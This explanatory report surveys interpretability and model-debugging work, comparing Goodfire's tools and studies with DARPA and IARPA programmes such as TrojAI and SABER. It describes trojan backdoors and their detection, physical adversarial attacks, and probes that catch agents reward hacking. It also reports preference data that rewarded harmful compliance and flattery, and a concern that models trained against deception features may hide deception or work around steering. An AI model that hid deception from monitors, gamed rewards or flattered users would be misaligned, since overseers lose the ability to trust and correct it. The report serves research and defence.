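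2. Change the pixels in 512 small steps to raise the logit of the chosen class, while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. During these steps, keep resizing, rotating and shifting the picture at random, so that the pattern has to work at many sizes and positions.

The second and third steps look for the picture x that minimises

$$-h_c(T(x)) + L_{\text{hf}}(x)$$

where h is the logit of class c, T is the random change of size, angle and position, and L is the penalty on neighbouring pixels. Without the penalty and the random changes, the search tends to end in noise that raises the logit but means nothing to a person.

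Even a recognisable picture may be a poor guide to how the classifier handles photographs. Earlier in 2023, a group led by Robert Geirhos had found that networks process such generated pictures very differently from real ones. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore ranked the activations for the prototype in each layer and correlated this ranking with the one for the average of 100 photographs of the class. The table gives the mean correlation over all layers and 11 ImageNet classes.

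| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three example classes, pictures from an older method scored between 0.22 and 0.33, while the prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61. This is clearly an improvement, but beating real photographs is less remarkable than it sounds, because every photograph has peculiarities that disappear in an average, and a generated picture can score well by having few of them. The method also uses some data. To choose the random changes, the researchers tried 125 settings and kept the one that scored best against 100 photographs of goldfish, a class they left out of the later comparison.

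### Gowns, mortarboards and faces

ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face. The face in its prototype for "mortarboard", the square graduation cap, was much weaker. From these pictures, Tagade and Rumbelow hypothesized that the classifier would do worse on gowns worn by darker-skinned people and would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. They tested both hypotheses on pictures from the internet.

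| Pictures | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Gown, lighter-skinned wearer | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gown, darker-skinned wearer | 60.0% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboard, no face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard and face, no gown | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both differences go in the predicted direction, but the evidence on skin colour is weak. With 50 pictures in each group, the formula that the TrojAI researchers used for satellite images gives a z of only 1.3, so the difference could easily be chance. The count is also uncertain, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. However, the training images over-represent lighter-skinned people, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. The difference for mortarboards is larger, though the researchers do not report how many pictures they used.

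A hypothesis from a prototype avoids the selection effect that misled readers of Domino's slices, because nobody assembles a group of errors first. However, someone still has to notice the face and guess what it means, and two hypotheses about one pair of classes do not show how often such guesses are right. Tagade and Rumbelow also acknowledge but do not address an objection from Geirhos's group that someone can manipulate a network so that its generated pictures are misleading.

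They also suggested that if a model learns a task people cannot do, its prototypes might reveal unknown patterns in the data. Leap Labs later turned to this kind of work with its Discovery Engine, which trains models on scientific datasets and extracts the patterns they learn.

### From steering features to hiring an agent

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, started with language models. Its first product, Ember, let developers inspect a model's features and steer them by holding them at a chosen strength while the model ran. In the talk *Why AI engineers should care about interpretability*, Bissell (2025), a member of Goodfire's staff, illustrates steering with a chatbot whose concept of the Golden Gate Bridge stays active in every conversation. Steering can change a model's behaviour, but a developer who wants to know why a model fails must first find the right feature.

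Goodfire withdrew the steering interface in February 2026 and released Silico in April. With Silico, an engineer can look up which inputs activate a neuron, trace what influences it, and strengthen or suppress it. An agent plans and runs many of the experiments. In *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, told MIT Technology Review that agents could now do much of the interpretability work that the company had used people for. Silico needs access to a model's internals, so most customers can examine open models but not ChatGPT or Gemini.

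The article gives the example of models that wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9. An engineer might find that neurons associated with the Bible are active, because verse 9.11 comes after verse 9.9, and retrain the model to avoid using them for arithmetic. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 shows why the engineer should switch those neurons off before retraining and check whether the answer changes.

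Silico began as an internal tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers can cost more than a million dollars.

On its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises that customers can see when predictions come from spurious correlations, remove confounders and diagnose failures before release. The page gives no figures on how often the agent's diagnoses are right. TrojAI's format, which uses sealed models with known defects, could measure this.

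### An Alzheimer's classifier and the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's most detailed public study of a classifier dates from January 2026, before Silico's release. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA. The training data included cell-free DNA, short fragments that circulate in the blood. The data also included methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active.

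To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades, which turns each DNA fragment from a blood sample into an embedding. The classifier combines the embeddings from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one embedding for the person and predicts whether they have the disease. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

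Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to differences in methylation but not to fragment length, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes two analyses of the embeddings. In the first, researchers trained simple probes to predict a fragment's methylation and length from its embedding. The probes predicted both accurately, which shows that the classifier could use either property but not that it does.

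For the second analysis, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

The researchers then built a much simpler classifier to find out whether fragment length alone could predict the disease:

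1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, for each of 354 genome regions. This gave 2,478 candidate features.
2. For each person, they replaced the values of each measure with their ranks across the regions. This should reduce the effect of differences between laboratories. If a procedure shortened every fragment by the same amount, for example, the ranks of the medians would stay the same, but the ranks of some other measures, such as the share of fragments below a fixed length, could still change.
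3. They drew 100 random samples from the training group and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of them.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on 25 people from another study, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

For comparison, they applied the same procedure to two known kinds of signal, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from.

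| Features | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance on people from a different study, which is encouraging given how many candidate features there were for 81 people. The evidence that length is a better signal than methylation is weaker, because the intervals overlap widely. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, moving one of them from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 0.08.

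The simple classifier only tests whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's. The evidence that the original classifier relies on length comes from the gradient estimate. A more direct test of that reliance would switch off the nine features, or change the fragment lengths in the input, and measure how much the diagnoses change.

Fragment length could also be a shortcut. Goodfire acknowledges that it may reflect the disease or how the data were collected. For example, if clinics had stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the storage might have changed the fragments. The result on the second group makes such an explanation less likely, unless both studies handled their samples the same way.

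The researchers also tried the combined classifier on data from a Parkinson's study, where its AUROC was 0.51. They take this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned something about how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

Goodfire claims more in its marketing than in its study. On its *Life Sciences* page, the company calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The study calls it an early proof of concept and says that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. Goodfire's customer story credits the work to the Ember platform, so the work is not evidence of what Silico's agent can do. The study also does not examine which patients the classifier misdiagnoses, which a clinic would need to know before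 using it.

### Reading a dataset before training on it

In June 2026, Goodfire presented a way to check preference data, before training, for anything unwanted that a language model might learn from it. Developers use this data to shape a model's behaviour. Each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. The marks work like class labels, so the model can learn any property that often goes with "chosen" as a shortcut, whether or not the developers wanted to reward it.

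Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied the method to Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs. They ran the answers through Llama-3.1-8B, which they had not yet trained on the preferences, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and separately grouped pairs of answers about similar things. For a feature group R and a pair of answers i, they computed

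$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} (c_{ig} - r_{ig})$$

where c is 1 if feature g is active in the chosen answer and 0 if not, and r is the same for the rejected answer. They then compared the average of u within a group of answer pairs with the average in the rest of the dataset.

Suppose R contains a single feature for web links. Among pairs about sensitive topics, the feature is active in 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, so the average of u is 0.4. If the average for other pairs is 0.1, the difference is 0.3, and the method predicts that training will teach the model to add links to answers about sensitive topics. Subtracting the average for other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

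To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. Across feature groups, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another version, which starts from groups of similar prompts and predicts how the answers to those prompts will change, had an R² of 0.58. Many of these prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, and may be too small to have a visible effect.

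Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports only the 0.9 figure. It argues that the method has an important advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, but gives no comparison. The prompts for the check came from Dolci, so the figures do not show how well the predictions hold for other prompts.

The searches found specific problems. Some pairs rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests presented as fiction, and after training it was more likely to comply with harmful requests. Others taught it to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its overall tendency to flatter hardly changed. One group rewarded vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which no developer would have thought to test for.

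### Which lessons the researchers could remove

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted property. They removed examples or words that express it, added a prompt during training that asks for it, steered the model's internal activity, or changed the reward. The last method, reward shaping, replaces the reward r of an answer with

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

where s measures how strongly the answer shows the property and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose two answers differ only in their links, and the one with links has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 2. If s is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, then λ = 0.5 makes both rewards 2, and the model gains nothing by adding links. SHIFT removes a cue from a finished classifier, whereas reward shaping is meant to keep the model from learning it.

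The researchers first tested the four methods on planted defects. They changed 5% of the training data to give the model a habit such as bringing up goblins, which it then did in about half of its answers on a set of benchmark tasks. The methods greatly reduced the goblin mentions and four other planted habits, though removing words worked less well for diffuse habits such as overconfidence. Goodfire says in its announcement that this experiment shows it can both find and fix a known fault, but the paper presents it as a test of the fixes. The researchers had made separate examples of each habit to specify what the methods should remove.

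Results on Dolci's own defects were mixed. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. For four problems tied to particular kinds of prompt, the best method reduced the unwanted behaviour on average, but the improvement was statistically significant only for invented web links. According to the announcement, some invented links and flattery about physics remained.

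The researchers think these behaviours are hard to remove because they overlap with others. They deleted the questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of such stories in the data from an earlier training stage, so correctly identifying the harmful examples in one dataset would not have fixed the model.

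Targeting a single formatting habit caused a similar problem. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text, for instance, tables and emojis often became less frequent too. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise than simple probes, but had a smaller effect on the targeted habit.

### Outside criticism and the autumn of 2026

Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told MIT Technology Review that Silico looked useful, but objected to Goodfire's claim that it turns training into precision engineering. "In reality, they are adding precision to the alchemy," Bereska said. The results on Dolci fit this description, because the researchers could often predict what a model would learn but had to find out by trial which correction would work, and sometimes none did.

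According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, AI safety researchers have debated whether using interpretability during training makes it less useful as an independent check. If training penalises a model for a feature that marks deception, the model might stop deceiving, or it might represent deception in a way that the feature no longer captures. In a related result, Bhalla and colleagues found that after they steered a model towards refusal during training, the same steering had less influence on it, even when they recalculated the direction for the trained model. They suggest that the model has an incentive to work around such an intervention.

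OpenAI took an interest in Goodfire after its own models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November, reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times while staff were trying to understand the breaches. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

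That work casts doubt on the need for sparse autoencoders, on which both the Alzheimer's study and the analysis of Dolci depend. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread well-known cases of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the confusion in InceptionV1, the image network behind many early findings, came from its design. After a few ordinary improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

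Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up study of language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons have short descriptions and behave predictably. If this holds up, an engineer could examine a classifier directly without worrying about information that an autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons of Pythia-70M, but that model was tiny by 2026 standards, and neurons may be easier to understand in newer networks.

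## How public programmes and companies differ

DARPA and IARPA funded research on failures mainly to help people decide whether to rely on a model, whereas Goodfire mostly sells to people who want to build better models. The table compares the US programmes with companies that sell interpretability tools, chiefly Goodfire.

| | Public programmes | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Main user | Analyst, tester or buyer who must decide whether to rely on a model | Developer who wants to improve a model |
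| Sign of success | User studies, scores on sealed models | Better models, paying customers |
| What they publish | Competing methods' scores, including poor ones, and final reports | Research papers and selected customer results |
| What keeps a tool going | Another contract | Sales and the company's plans |

### Relying on a model or improving it

An agency can reject a supplier's model on a TrojAI detector's score alone, but the score gives the developer little help in repairing the model. Goodfire's study of the Alzheimer's classifier, by contrast, was more useful to the developers than it would be to a clinic.

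A recent agreement shows the same difference among outside assessors. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. By contrast, the evaluation group Apollo Research will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

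### Contracts and investments

On November 7, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and NRTK, the Pentagon's open-source tools for saliency maps and image degradation. On May 4, Kitware (2026) announced another contract, worth $4 million over two years, for a DARPA programme called SABER.

Goodfire works with much larger sums. On April 17, 2025, less than a year after its founding, the company announced a $50 million investment from Anthropic and others (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The Information reports that OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

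Goodfire's two funding rounds total about 32 times the value of Kitware's two contracts, but this ratio is weak evidence about public and private spending as a whole. The contracts are only two of many, and they pay for specified work, while investors buy a share in a company they expect to grow. Goodfire's valuation is also not evidence that its diagnoses are right.

### What SABER tests

DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is about opponents who try to make a system fail. According to DARPA, much earlier work dealt with natural changes in a model's input, such as unfamiliar surroundings. DARPA also points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated deliberate attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and have access to the model's internals. The results may therefore not carry over to military operations.

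DARPA asked bidders for red-teaming tools, which testers use to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Kitware is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests of ground vehicles and rotary-wing aircraft. A physical attack changes something in front of the sensor, for instance by putting a printed pattern on an object, and does not require access to the model.

Kitware plans to follow each attack from the sensor data through the AI's decision to the system's resulting action. This matters because fooling a classifier does not always change what the whole system does. In the photo-captioning system that Microsoft's researchers studied with Pandora, for example, a later component sometimes corrected an earlier one's mistake. A system can also fail even though its classifier is sound. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently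 Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the environment in which a model runs counts as a valid attack.

The same document limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that label or detect things, and excludes language models. Field tests of this kind can show when a system fails under attack. To repair it, engineers would still have to work out whether the sensor, the classifier or a later component caused the failure.

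### Sealed tests and satisfied customers

Public programmes have better evidence than companies on whether a method works. DARPA's Explainable AI programme asked its teams for user studies with control conditions, and NIST tested TrojAI teams' detectors on models that the teams could not inspect. Reese and colleagues consider these tests crucial because NIST could include kinds of triggers and models that the teams had not seen.

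Teams can tune a method to the test. When the evaluators varied the properties of the TrojAI models, many detectors handled a new network design or dataset but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and training length. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams had put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. A buyer rarely knows these details about a supplier's model, and so cannot tell whether a detector's published score applies to it.

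Public programmes have the advantage of paying rival teams to work on the same problem. The TrojAI evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although combining detectors helped less consistently on the held-out models. A company that tests only its own product could not have made this comparison.

Goodfire's evidence consists mainly of completed projects. In its 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (invented statements) by using interpretability during training, and names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. These settings are more realistic than a laboratory task with a planted defect, and customers who keep paying presumably find the work useful. But the announcement lists only successes, so a prospective customer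 cannot tell how often a project fails to find the cause of a problem.

Goodfire publishes its methods. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to obtain a reward, and a full paper is publicly available. Outsiders can examine the technique, but the results of private customer projects are harder to check.

### What TrojAI passed on to industry

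The section of the final TrojAI report on the programme's commercial and governmental impact mostly describes what a trojan could do, such as cause a power cut, and why companies should secure their supply of data and models. In that section, Reese and colleagues name no company or agency that has adopted one of the programme's detectors. Some may have done so without disclosing it, since organisations may not want to reveal how they check their models, and intelligence agencies rarely do.

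The programme made its datasets public, and researchers around the world used them to develop new methods. Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. Some knowledge probably reached industry, because the research teams included staff from the chip designer Arm and the defence contractor Peraton.

Late in the programme, the teams also worked on a problem closer to what a company faces, with one suspicious model and little or no data for comparison. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspicious one. If the original contains a trojan, it differs statistically from its students, presumably because they learn its ordinary behaviour but do not fully reproduce the trojan's hidden behaviour.

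Companies can also follow the report's advice without using a TrojAI detector. The report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use, check where models come from, and monitor them afterwards. Reese and colleagues list several tasks for future research, including methods that present their findings in a form human operators can interpret.

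### Eighteen practitioners and a room classifier

Good test scores and large investments don't show whether engineers use these methods in their daily work. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 people who built machine learning systems for companies or public organisations. All had at least three years of experience in their field, but four had developed computer vision models only a few times.

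Each interview lasted about an hour and centred on an imaginary case in which an intern had built a classifier to help blind people by recognising five kinds of room, and had then left the company. Participants received the classifier's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and some test photographs with its predictions. They had to explain how they would decide whether it was ready for use.

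The researchers had hidden several problems in the case. For instance, every living room in the training data contained a television, and no other kind of room did. The training photographs were polished pictures from the web, but users would take their own at home.

Most participants started by looking at the classifier's wrong predictions. Only two mentioned that natural changes such as poor lighting might cause errors, and only six worried about confident mistakes of a kind nobody had anticipated. About three quarters of the 14 participants with more vision experience discussed searching for hidden problems only when the interviewer asked. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." This is risky because an accurate classifier can rely on irrelevant cues, as the horse classifier did with copyright tags.

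Participants formed many hypotheses about what the classifier had learned, but only three tested them directly. One would have looked for a property the kitchens shared, such as the colour white, covered everything that was not white, and checked whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. The remaining participants usually proposed changing something, retraining the model and seeing whether it improved. The classifier may improve simply because it has more data, so an improvement after retraining is weak evidence for a particular cause without a comparison like the one Cabrera and colleagues made with general photographs.

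The participants used almost no tools from research. Nobody mentioned Deblinder, which organises people's guesses about a model's errors, or the feature analysis behind Barlow, though both were among the tools Balayn and colleagues had looked for. The main exception was saliency maps, which participants used to look for problems in the data, to judge whether a model had learned anything sensible, as a last check before release, and to explain a model to clients. Using them to explain a model to clients is risky, since a map can look reasonable even when the classifier is defective.

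Balayn and colleagues attribute the low use mainly to a lack of awareness, and suggest that researchers do more to tell practitioners about their tools. Their interviews indicate that this would not be enough. When they showed the more experienced participants unfamiliar kinds of explanation, only half could think of a use for them. Participants with little computer vision experience could not see how to use even saliency maps.

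The study is small, and people describing an imaginary project may leave out things they would do in a real one. It also predates Silico, whose agent runs many of the experiments these practitioners skipped. There is still little research of this kind. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) noted a lack of work on practitioners' views in another interview study, *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*

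### How long tools last

XAITK came out of a DARPA programme that ended in 2021, and Kitware was still receiving funding to develop it in late 2024. It survived because a different part of the Defense Department found a use for it in testing. Because the code is open source, anyone can keep using it after funding ends, though someone has to update it as other software changes.

Goodfire's products have changed faster. In April 2025, Goodfire described Ember as its flagship platform. Ten months later, it withdrew Ember's steering interface, so engineers who had built test procedures around it would have had to replace them. The sparse autoencoders that Goodfire open-sourced in January 2025 do not depend on the company in the same way, because users can keep their own copies.

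A company's tool can last when it becomes part of a larger product, as Microsoft's Error Analysis did. Public tools can become outdated while their code still works, and Reese and colleagues see traditional trojan detectors this way. They also think TrojAI is ending too soon, although they expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Companies have also run careful user studies, as Microsoft did for Barlow, and published disappointing results, as Google DeepMind did for its sparse autoencoders. Both companies could fund research that did not directly support a product. But a start-up that sells interpretability has more to lose from a negative result.

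Public money often goes to companies. Kitware wrote much of the Pentagon's software for explaining image models, and Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics were among the teams in DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The terms of the work probably matter more than the type of organisation. A company under a TrojAI contract had to submit its detector to a sealed test, but a company selling a similar service to private customers faces no such requirement.

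Public programmes fund methods that examine a model's internals as well as methods that treat it as a black box. European public money, for example, supported SemanticLens, which examines a network's individual neurons. Its audit of a skin cancer classifier could help both a tester judging the classifier and a developer repairing it.

Companies also depend on openly released research materials. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, describes how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour in a language model. Outside researchers could not do the same analysis on a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data secret.
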